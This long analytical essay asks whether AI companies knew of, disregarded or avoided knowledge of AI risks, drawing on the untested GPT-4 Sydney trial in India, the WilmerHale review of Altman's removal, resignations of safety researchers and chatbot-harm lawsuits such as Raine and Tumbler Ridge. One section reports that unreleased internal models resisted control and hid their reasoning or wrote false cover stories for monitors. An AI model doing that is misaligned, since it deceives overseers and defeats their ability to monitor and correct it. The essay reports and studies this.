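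Users may have noticed problems with the chatbot Sydney about three months before it became notorious. On 23 November 2022, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, wrote on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed," according to Fortune (2023). Sydney became notorious the following February, after it made similarly disturbing remarks to a New York Times columnist. Fortune could not confirm that Gupta's exchange was authentic, and it is not certain that GPT-4 produced it. But anyone at Microsoft who read the forum could have seen the complaint before February.

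Microsoft's account of the test changed:

- As Semafor reported in 2023, the company did not at first reveal that it had tested the chatbot in India, or what it had learned there.
- Later that year it told the British government that the joint safety board had reviewed GPT-4. That can be true if the review came after the test, but the response gave it as an example of the process working.
- Its spokesperson Frank Shaw then told the New York Times that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4.
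- Microsoft finally confirmed that they had. Madhyamam places this after the New Yorker's article of April 2026, but its second-hand account is weak evidence for the date.

The denial may have been an honest mistake by a spokesperson who had asked the wrong team, but it was still a false public statement about whether a powerful model had skipped its safety review.

Whether Altman hid the test from the board depends on whether he knew about it by the day of the meeting. TBPN presents his silence as a failure to disclose, whereas Madhyamam reports that OpenAI's leaders did not know about the test at the time. If he did know, he left out a breach of the main safety process the two companies shared.

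### The law firm's review

After Altman returned, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the events around his removal. From December 2023 to March 2024, the firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's published summary, WilmerHale found that the old board's decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security," but from a loss of trust in Altman. It found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal." It also criticised them for acting quickly and without a full inquiry. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, later agreed in a deposition that the process was rushed, and blamed the board's inexperience.

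WilmerHale's finding that the old board's decision to dismiss Altman did not arise from a concern about product safety does not rule out that the board dismissed him for misinforming it about safety. A director who was told that a model had passed its safety review, and then learned that it had not, might want to dismiss the person who misinformed her even if she thought the model was harmless. WilmerHale also concluded that the board's public statement, which accused Altman of not being consistently candid, accurately gave its reasons.

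Taylor and his fellow director Larry Summers later described the review's result more broadly than the published summary did. According to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*, they wrote in the Economist, in answer to Toner and McCauley, that the review had rejected the idea that "any kind of AI safety concern" made it necessary to replace Altman. The summary does not mention GPT-4 Turbo or the test in India, and Fortune (2024) noted that it did not explain what caused the loss of trust.

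Outsiders cannot consult a fuller version, because the New Yorker found that the investigation had produced no written report, according to Tech Brew.

Companies have ordinary reasons to avoid writing such a report. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle*, the lawyer Jason de Bretteville said that boards like to use law firms because attorney-client privilege protects the firms' findings, and that publishing those findings is rarely in a company's interest. OpenAI had particular reason to be cautious because Musk was suing it and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it.

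These reasons are a better explanation for keeping a report secret than for not having one written, since privilege can protect a written report too. Without a report, people who missed the briefings had to rely on the memories of those who attended. OpenAI elected three new directors on the day it announced that the review was complete. They joined a board that had just expressed full confidence in Altman, and they had no report in which to check the reasons.

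Pentalpha did not tell its own lawyer that it had copied the fryer. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's committee similarly withheld a crucial fact from WilmerHale. The committee asked questions and heard the answers. The missing report is therefore some evidence that its members wanted few others to know what they learned, but not that they avoided learning it.

### Was the board deceived, or did it look away?

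A board avoids knowledge if its members suspect something and decline to ask about it, or arrange not to hear about it. A board that asks and receives a false answer is deceived. A board may also be badly informed because nobody thinks to tell it anything. The five questions have different answers for the old directors, Altman, Microsoft and the committee that hired WilmerHale.

| | Old directors | Altman | Microsoft, in India | Special committee |
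|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | Strong by autumn 2023 | No known suspicion of a particular danger | OpenAI had advised against the test | It knew what the old board had alleged |
| Available inquiry | Checking his statements with other executives | The joint safety review | The joint safety review | An outside investigation |
| Deliberate avoidance | None known; they checked some claims | He allegedly misstated whether a review was needed | It went ahead without approval | None known, but no written report |
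| Motive | None apparent | Faster releases and less oversight | Early feedback from users | Less legal risk and a stable company |
| Another explanation | Inexperience | Miscommunication | Staff may have thought a limited trial exempt | Normal legal caution |

The old directors look badly informed and, if Murati and Toner are right, deceived. But they tolerated this for too long. "I was used to the board not being informed about things," Toner testified. Under the Caremark rule, directors are supposed to make sure that information reaches them, and they had a year between ChatGPT's release and Altman's removal to do so. They could have required the Deployment Safety Board to send its decisions straight to them. If they never did, they were perhaps negligent, but they were not trying to stay uninformed.

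Altman is accused of keeping other people ignorant by misrepresenting whether a safety review had taken place or was necessary. No witness has identified a hazard that he knew about and hid, so the accusation falls short of concealment. Misrepresenting a review can do as much harm as hiding a bad result, because a director who believes that the panel has approved a model has no reason to ask what the panel found.

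Altman denies deceiving anyone. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), he testified that his removal resulted from miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. Musk's lawyer confronted him with sworn statements from four former colleagues, Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley, that he had lied to them or misled them. The four are not fully independent witnesses. According to TBPN, Murati complained to the board about how Altman managed the company, and Sutskever sent Toner self-destructing files documenting what he considered Altman's lies. Toner and McCauley therefore based their views partly on what the other two had told them.

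Murati's testimony is the hardest to dismiss. She described a conversation she took part in, and she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, so she was not defending a vote to remove him. But she now runs a competing AI company, and one false statement about a legal opinion does not show that Altman regularly made false statements.

Microsoft's conduct in India comes closest to avoidance, because a safety review existed for such cases and Microsoft did not wait for it. But Microsoft could have made the same decision out of impatience, so to show that it was avoiding the result, an accuser would need evidence that someone at the company expected the review panel to object to the model itself.

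Altman agreed to return only if there was a new board that was "stable" and "would work with me." Any chief executive whose directors had just dismissed him might ask for that. But Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience." Directors with less safety experience are easier to mislead, even by accident, because they are less likely to notice when an answer about a safety review is incomplete.

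## What do departing researchers' claims of being ignored show?

Several researchers have left OpenAI and Anthropic saying that the companies' leaders did not take safety seriously enough. When a researcher says that an executive heard a warning and went ahead anyway, the complaint is usually about disregard rather than willful blindness, because the executive had heard of the danger. But their claims differ widely, and some do not mention a rejected warning.

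### Who says that leaders would not act?

Jan Leike came closest to describing rejected warnings. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Salib quotes his complaint that his team had spent months "sailing against the wind." Altman replied on X that Leike was right that OpenAI had a lot more to do and that the company was committed to doing it, so he knew of the criticism by then.

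Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who left OpenAI the same year, made broader claims. Kokotajlo, who risked his equity to be free to speak, said he had lost confidence in the company's approach to safety. Saunders told a Senate subcommittee that September that he had lost faith in OpenAI to make responsible decisions about AGI on its own. OpenAI told its critics that year that it was proud of its safety record. Both men were judging how OpenAI's leaders would behave in future rather than reporting that they had refused a particular request.

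Steven Adler faulted OpenAI for not testing for sycophancy, but he had left before the problem appeared in April 2025. His criticism therefore does not show that the company's leaders heard it in time.

### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 and criticized the company's approach in an essay for The Atlantic. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error," according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He argued that this approach makes failures inevitable and that the stakes rise as the technology becomes more capable.

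Even a small risk adds up over many launches. If each launch had, for illustration, a 5 percent chance of a serious failure, 12 launches would have a 46 percent chance of producing at least one. OpenAI could withdraw a chatbot that flattered its users and learn from the mistake. But Robinson asked readers to imagine agents that behave like ransomware gangs and lock hospitals' computer systems, where learning from the mistake would do little to make up for the harm.

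David Robinson, a former safety lead at OpenAI, wanted AI developers to copy nuclear power plants and busy airports, which use layers of backup so that one person's mistake does not cause a disaster. He also thought that new rules and laws would not be enough, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He told NPR in an interview that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

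OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). That week it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety tests, so it did not always put launches first.

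Robinson's essay is evidence against deliberate avoidance. He wrote that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices," but that OpenAI was failing to take enough care as it rushed from one launch to the next. People who want to find dangers but lack the time are not willfully blind. He objects to the policy of learning from models in use, which the company openly defends.

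### What did Coxon say about Anthropic?

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from a huge body of data. He wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly," and accused both of "gambling with our lives."

Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, not fake. Coxon said researchers could see the hazards clearly but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

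MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that neither company responded immediately and that Anthropic had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote publicly that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. OpenAI said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements, according to Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026).

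A week later, Coxon explained his disagreement with Anthropic in more detail, according to a Business Insider account relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026). He said Anthropic's leaders had largely started the latest race to build self-improving AI, because they believed such a race was inevitable. He thought inevitability was no reason to join. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told CNN that if the company moved too slowly, the wrong people would control the technology.

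Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei all describe Anthropic as aware of the hazard, so willful blindness is the wrong charge. They disagree about whether Anthropic is justified in continuing, and the answer determines whether it is being reckless. Amodei's defence works only if Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would overtake it if it stopped. That may be true, but any developer in a race can claim to be more careful than its rivals.

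### Researchers who left for other reasons

News reports often group resignations together. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) added Miles Brundage to a list of losses that already included Leike. But Brundage had told OpenAI's leaders that the company was not ready for AGI, and he did not expect them to disagree. He left partly because OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had become too much for him, although he thought some limits were reasonable.

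10News' *AI safety shake-up* groups two departures from February 2026. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising, which she criticised in a New York Times essay. Advertising could give OpenAI a reason not to study how ChatGPT affects its users, but that is a worry about the future, not a report that anyone had stopped a study.

Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026) quotes Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic, as writing that "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most." He said he had seen this in himself, in the organisation and in society. His remark is too general to show that Anthropic's leaders rejected a warning.

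### Are the strongest internal models too dangerous to release?

In November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The article drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. In tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to control, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

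Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It said that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had already delayed pretraining a recent model to allow more security work. Anthropic is right about internal models, since most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack came from one that OpenAI never meant to release.

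If the sources are right, the companies' tests succeeded in revealing that the models were hard to control. The companies had not released those models, so nobody could yet accuse them of doing that despite the results. Whether they disregarded the results by continuing to use and train the models internally depends on what precautions they took.

Several employees also told Mills that executives had become out of touch with how severe the risks were. This is the only complaint in the article that suggests executives were unaware of the risks. Altman had publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Amodei had written an essay about pacing it. Both had evidently heard the general warning, though they may not have understood what their own researchers were seeing.

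### When does a rejected warning show that leaders knew?

An executive can hear a warning without knowing that it is true. An executive who believes it and releases the model anyway is disregarding a hazard, and one who thinks it very likely true but refuses to check is avoiding knowledge. One who honestly thinks the researcher is wrong is doing neither, though the decision may be careless.

These cases can look the same to the researcher, who gave a warning and then saw the company release the model. A resignation statement therefore usually shows that leaders had reason for suspicion, but not what they believed or why they refused. The executive's reply to the warning would be much more informative, especially if it gave a reason.

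Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade is a forecast, so Anthropic's leaders might be mistaken to dismiss it, but that would not be willful blindness.

### Was anyone refused an inquiry?

Leike's complaint about computing power is the clearest claim by a departing researcher that OpenAI denied an inquiry the resources it needed. But his team was looking for a way to control future systems, so the shortage hindered research on an unsolved problem rather than an investigation of a suspected fault in an existing model.

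Kokotajlo and Brundage described obstacles to publishing. These obstacles mainly keep outsiders uninformed, because a company can still learn from research it blocks from publication. The company may also stay uninformed if researchers stop studying subjects they cannot write about. Neither man has said that an executive stopped a study for fear of its result.

Executives reportedly gave a more specific refusal than those described in the resignation statements when they replied to the two employees who complained about monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in. That account includes the warning, the group that received it and the reason they gave for not acting on it. Departing researchers seldom provide as much detail, perhaps partly because the details are confidential.

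### How reliable are the people who leave?

| Who spoke | What they could see | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Leike | Led alignment work and argued with OpenAI's leaders directly | His own team lost the argument over resources, and he joined a competitor |
| Kokotajlo | Worked at OpenAI until April 2024 | Saw nothing from inside after that |
| Robinson | Oversaw safety reports for 12 launches | Helped run the process he criticises |
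| Coxon | Trained models at both companies | Spent only four months at Anthropic |
| Axios's sources | Knew about internal debates | Anonymous, and some were outside the companies |

Expertise makes a witness more credible only on subjects the witness knows. Robinson also led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, according to the Chinese technology outlet ifanr, so he is an excellent witness on whether launches left time for care, but a weaker one on what executives privately feared. Coxon knew how the companies trained models, but that does not make him an expert on human extinction. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), one senior House Democrat said that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

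Giving up money is a sign of sincerity, but a stronger one if the person could have kept the money by staying quiet. Kokotajlo risked equity he had already earned by refusing to promise silence. Coxon also gave up equity, according to Solender, but he had been at Anthropic for only four months. If Anthropic's shares vest as OpenAI's did, with nothing in the first year, he would have lost his even if he had left quietly.

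ifanr reports that some sceptics on X wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how much equity they hold and how much they have sold. That would be useful, but it would not always support the sceptics' doubts, because a former employee who still owns shares loses money if a warning hurts the company.

Agreement between witnesses is more persuasive when they worked separately. Leike and Robinson did different jobs at OpenAI and left more than two years apart, but both said that launches crowded out safety. Hubinger's agreement with Coxon is less independent, because he was answering Coxon's post, but it is still valuable because he was criticising his own employer's readiness.

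The people who speak are also an unusual sample. Let w be the fraction of departing staff who are worried, a the chance that a worried person speaks publicly, and b the chance that an unworried one does:

share of public statements that are warnings = (w × a) ÷ (w × a + (1 − w) × b)

If only 10 percent of staff are worried, but half of them speak out compared with 2 percent of the rest, about 74 percent of the statements will be warnings. If fear of the company means only 5 percent of the worried group speak out, the share falls to about 22 percent, although opinion has not changed. Counting resignation letters is therefore a poor way to measure what staff think. The 394 signatures on OpenAI's petition about pacing are a better guide. However, proving that an executive refused a particular test takes only one witness, preferably one who has the email.

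Silence and polite farewells are just as hard to interpret. Ilya Sutskever led Superalignment with Leike and left the same week. Goldman and Kahn report that he wrote in his farewell that he trusted OpenAI to make AGI safe and good for people. But he had voted to remove its chief executive six months earlier, and OpenAI's standard exit papers still forbade criticism of the company when he wrote the farewell.

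## What do the chatbot harm lawsuits say the companies knew?

The families suing chatbot companies describe deaths that have already happened, whereas departing researchers mostly warned about future disasters. The families' cases depend heavily on whether they can show that the companies knew of the danger.

### How much must a plaintiff prove about knowledge?

A family can win a strict liability claim for defective design without proving what the company knew, by showing that the product was defective and caused the harm. A negligence claim depends on what a reasonably careful company would have known. To win a failure-to-warn claim in California, a plaintiff must show that the company knew of the risk or could have learned of it from the science of the time.

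Punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim, require the most proof. Under section 3294 of California's Civil Code, a plaintiff can win them by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that the defendant consciously disregarded other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must be at fault. If a junior moderator reads a user's suicidal messages and tells nobody, the user's family can use this to prove negligence, but they will probably not get punitive damages unless someone senior also knew. Senior managers therefore have a reason not to ask what moderators are seeing.

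The plaintiffs in the main cases mostly allege disregard, meaning that the company knew of the danger and carried on. They do not rely on willful blindness, and if they fail to prove that the company knew, they can fall back on negligence.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, together with its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide earlier that year. She alleges in her complaint that he was messaging a chatbot that imitated a Game of Thrones character moments before his death (Brittain, 2025, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit*).

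Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had worked on chatbot technology at Google before they founded Character.AI. Google later rehired both, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026).

Garcia based her claim about knowledge on this history. She alleged that Google had decided in 2021 not to launch the founders' model, and that its employees had worried that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text." *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the allegation from the court's ruling. The allegation attributes the concern to Google employees rather than to the founders, but Shazeer and De Freitas were working on the technology there and had ample opportunity to hear it.

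In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let nearly all of the case continue. She wrote that the allegations could support "a plausible inference" that Google had "actual knowledge" that Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. Knowledge mattered because Garcia accused Google of aiding Character Technologies, a claim that requires knowing about the wrong. But a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Conway did not find that Google knew anything. Goldman points out that she also could not consider what Google had done to correct the problem after 2021.

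The inference was generous, because worrying that people will read too much into a machine's words is very different from knowing that a particular app endangers teenagers. Still, Google's decision not to launch suggests that it took some of the risk seriously. If Garcia was right, Google showed disregard by helping another company take a risk that it had declined to take itself.

Character.AI said it cared deeply about its users' safety, and Google said it had not created, designed or managed the app. The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protects chatbot output. According to MTSU, Conway was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech at that stage, though she let Character.AI assert its users' right to receive it. She dismissed only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, because Garcia had not properly alleged outrageous conduct (Law360's *Google, Character.AI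 Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The companies also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026) reports that the documents did not disclose the terms. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)), so no jury heard what Google's employees had known in 2021.

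### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died in California in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT regularly for homework in September 2024 and came to confide in it. His parents allege that it gave him information about suicide and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

The Raines sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August 2025 and amended their complaint that October. The amendment changed their theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages, according to TIME. To prove intentional misconduct, their lawyers must show that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. The amended complaint still includes claims for defective design, failure to warn and negligence, so the Raines could win without proving intent.

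The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image Raine sent. According to the complaint, the system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 percent confidence and 23 with more than 90 percent. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory had also recorded his age. The lawyers allege that OpenAI's systems still never stopped a conversation.

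It is unclear when the software produced these scores. Fortune (2025) reported the figure of 377 the day after the Raines sued, and plaintiffs normally get a company's internal records later than that. The lawyers cite OpenAI's Moderation API, which outside developers can also use, so they may have run Raine's messages through it after his death. If so, the scores would show what OpenAI could have detected, but not what it did detect at the time.

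The lawyers also allege that the tool assigned a risk score of 0 percent to a photograph Raine sent shortly before his death. This partly helps OpenAI, because its software may not have detected the danger when it was most urgent. But a system that judges each image separately will miss a danger that is obvious from months of earlier messages. According to the complaint, OpenAI could analyse whole conversations for signs of a crisis.

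The family's case against OpenAI's leaders rests partly on changes to ChatGPT's rules. The family alleges that ChatGPT originally refused outright to answer questions about self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o after a week of safety tests, OpenAI told the model to let users feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation." On 12 February 2025, OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care in risky situations. Raine's use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, the family says.

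If the Raines have described the changes correctly, OpenAI made them deliberately, but it is harder to show that they were reckless. A blunt refusal can leave a suicidal person alone, and counsellors learn to keep listening. The Raines acknowledge in their complaint that the 2024 rules also required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests and offer crisis resources. Their argument about testing is stronger, because a company that tells a chatbot to stay in such conversations has good reason to find out how it behaves after hundreds of messages.

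On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, the kind of use the Raines describe. The post does not show that OpenAI knew of the weakness before April 2025.

In its answer to the suit that November, OpenAI denied causing Raine's death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that his suicidal thoughts predated his use of it, and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. The referrals suggest that the safeguards often worked. They also make it harder to argue that his messages showed no signs of distress, since something in them evidently prompted ChatGPT to refer him to help.

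### The seven suits of November 2025

On 6 November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California. Four concern people aged 17 to 48 who died. The other three concern adults who survived what their lawyers call AI-related delusional disorder. The lawyers summarised the cases in a petition to coordinate them with Raine. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026).

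All seven lawsuits involve GPT-4o and harm that arose in or after April 2025, when OpenAI released a sycophantic update and withdrew it within days. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT's memory, human-like manner and flattery to make users dependent on it, released it without reasonable testing, and failed to warn of known hazards. The lawyers' summaries describe no specific warning that reached OpenAI's leaders, so they are better evidence that the harms followed a similar pattern than of what anyone at the company knew at the time.

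The suits did give OpenAI notice, however. Having received seven similar complaints in a day, it can hardly say that nobody had told it of the problem. Families whose relatives were harmed later therefore have an easier case than the Raines do for showing that the company knew. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in October 2026, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

### Tumbler Ridge

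Nobody has publicly shown that an OpenAI employee read Adam Raine's messages while he was alive. The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge cases say that employees read the messages at issue there, understood them and wanted to act.

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school, before killing herself. OpenAI's safety system had flagged her ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence, and the company closed the account in June 2025 without telling the police.

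The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits allege that two OpenAI employees reviewed a user's account, thought she posed a credible threat of serious harm, and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). OpenAI says it concluded that the threat did not meet its threshold for notifying police.

British Columbia has also sued, alleging that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the province bases this allegation on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. The allegation is no stronger than their accounts until someone repeats them under oath or produces the messages.

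If the allegations are true, OpenAI's staff investigated and its leaders rejected their advice, so willful blindness is the wrong charge. Whether the leaders showed disregard or only negligence depends on whether they believed the staff.

What happened after June looks closer to ignorance on OpenAI's part. OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI also described her complaining about updates from autumn 2025, months after it had closed her first account, so she had evidently regained access. A company that bans someone over talk of gun violence has good reason to check whether they return. If many of the refusals came after the ban, OpenAI's software was repeatedly detecting dangerous requests from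 someone the company had already banned. No public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI decided not to look for her.

OpenAI's main legal arguments do not depend on what it knew, so a dismissal based on them would not show that it didn't know. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, compares the company to a psychotherapist, because California psychotherapists must protect people their patients threaten. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, so it had no duty to warn anyone. It also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it does books and video games.

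In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence would be much harder to make about a user whose account OpenAI had closed over talk of gun violence.

In another case, an anonymous woman went to court to prevent anything worse from happening. Her *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026) asked a San Francisco court to make OpenAI cut off a particular user's access to ChatGPT and ensure that he had not opened new accounts. OpenAI could not claim ignorance about him after receiving that request, whatever it had known before.

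### What have the courts decided?

No court is publicly known to have found that a chatbot company in these cases was willfully blind or knew of the danger to a particular victim. The rulings so far mostly concern which claims may continue and where.

| Case | What the plaintiffs allege | What the company acknowledges | What a court has decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia | Google employees saw a danger in the technology in 2021 | No knowledge of a defect; the companies settled | The allegations could support an inference of knowledge |
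| Raine | OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages, and OpenAI knowingly loosened its rules | Its safeguards can weaken in long conversations | Nothing about knowledge |
| Seven suits of November 2025 | OpenAI failed to warn of known hazards | No knowledge of the danger to these users | One judge should handle them together with Raine |
| Tumbler Ridge | Reviewers wanted to alert the authorities, and leaders overruled them | It closed the account and did not notify police | The shooter's chats must become public, with redactions |

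Murphy's February 2026 order covered twelve cases, including Raine. OpenAI supported coordinating the cases, while the Raines opposed it. Until a coordinating judge took over, the order paused the cases and barred motions to force the disclosure of evidence, though the parties still had to negotiate over existing disputes. Coordination may save time overall, but the pause delayed the stage at which plaintiffs usually obtain internal emails. No trial date for Raine appears to be public.

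In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss a suit against OpenAI by the estate of a man who killed his mother and himself. OpenAI had argued that the suit duplicated one in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling therefore did not settle what the company knew.

By November 2026 OpenAI faced 41 suits over Tumbler Ridge. Thirty of them were filed in early September, after OpenAI withdrew from mediation, according to British Columbia's premier in The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia and has since asked the judge to dismiss them all.

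On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep all of Van Rootselaar's conversations secret and set their release for 8 December. Tactical advice and instructions for making weapons will stay sealed (Faisal, 2026, *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*). The conversations can show how alarming the messages were, but not what OpenAI's reviewers and leaders told one another about them. The reviewers' and leaders' notes from June 2025 would be far better evidence of what the company knew.

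### If software detects a danger, does the company know?

OpenAI treats threats to others differently from self-harm. In its August 2025 blog post, the company said a small team reviews conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others, and may refer imminent threats to the police. It said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. This policy may explain why employees reviewed Van Rootselaar's account but nobody is known to have reviewed Raine's.

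If no person sees an automated flag, it is hard to say that anyone at the company knew about the problem. Even a court that adds together what a company's employees know would have to stretch that doctrine to count an unread score in a database, because software is not an employee. But a company that sets up flagging without sending the flags to a person knows that flagged problems will go unnoticed.

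The same distinction applies to a chatbot company. Its managers may know that their software flags many suicidal users every week and that nobody reads the flags, without knowing anything about one boy in California. Knowing about the general hazard may be enough for negligence or failure to warn. To prove willful blindness to a particular user's danger, a plaintiff would have to show that someone at the company thought it highly probable that this user was in danger.

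Whether a flag makes danger probable depends on how rare the danger is. If a fraction b of users are in danger, the software catches a fraction h of them, and it wrongly flags a fraction f of everyone else, then:

chance that a flag is right = (b × h) ÷ (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

OpenAI claimed more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. Suppose, for illustration, that its software correctly flags 99 percent of users in danger and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others.

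| | Users at risk of suicide | Users planning an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed share of users | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| People in danger or dangerous | 700,000 | 700 |
| Correct flags | 693,000 | 693 |
| False alarms | About 699,000 | About 700,000 |
| Chance that a flag is right | About 50 percent | About 0.1 percent |

On these figures, a single flag for violence is nearly always a false alarm, and a company that reported every flag to the police would send them to about a thousand innocent people for each real attacker. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each flag, OpenAI would need about 1,460 full-time staff for the violence flags alone. The number of false alarms is therefore a serious reply to the charge that the company ignored its software's flags.

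The reply is weaker when flags accumulate. A user who triggers 20 self-harm flags a week for several weeks is much more likely to be in danger than one who triggers a single flag, although someone writing a bleak novel might trigger as many. Software could pass only repeated or high-scoring cases to a person, which would cost far less than having people read everything. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had already used human reviewers, so what they concluded matters more than the software's error rate.

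Reviewing users' chats also raises privacy concerns. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that it let "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent. OpenAI therefore faces suits both for reading too much and for failing to act on what it detected. If its contractors did read millions of chats for other purposes, OpenAI could have paid some of them to read the most alarming ones.

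ChatGPT could end a conversation, show a crisis line or alert a parent without any employee reading the chat, so privacy does not explain why the software did nothing more. The Raines' lawyers point out that ChatGPT already automatically refuses to reproduce copyrighted books.

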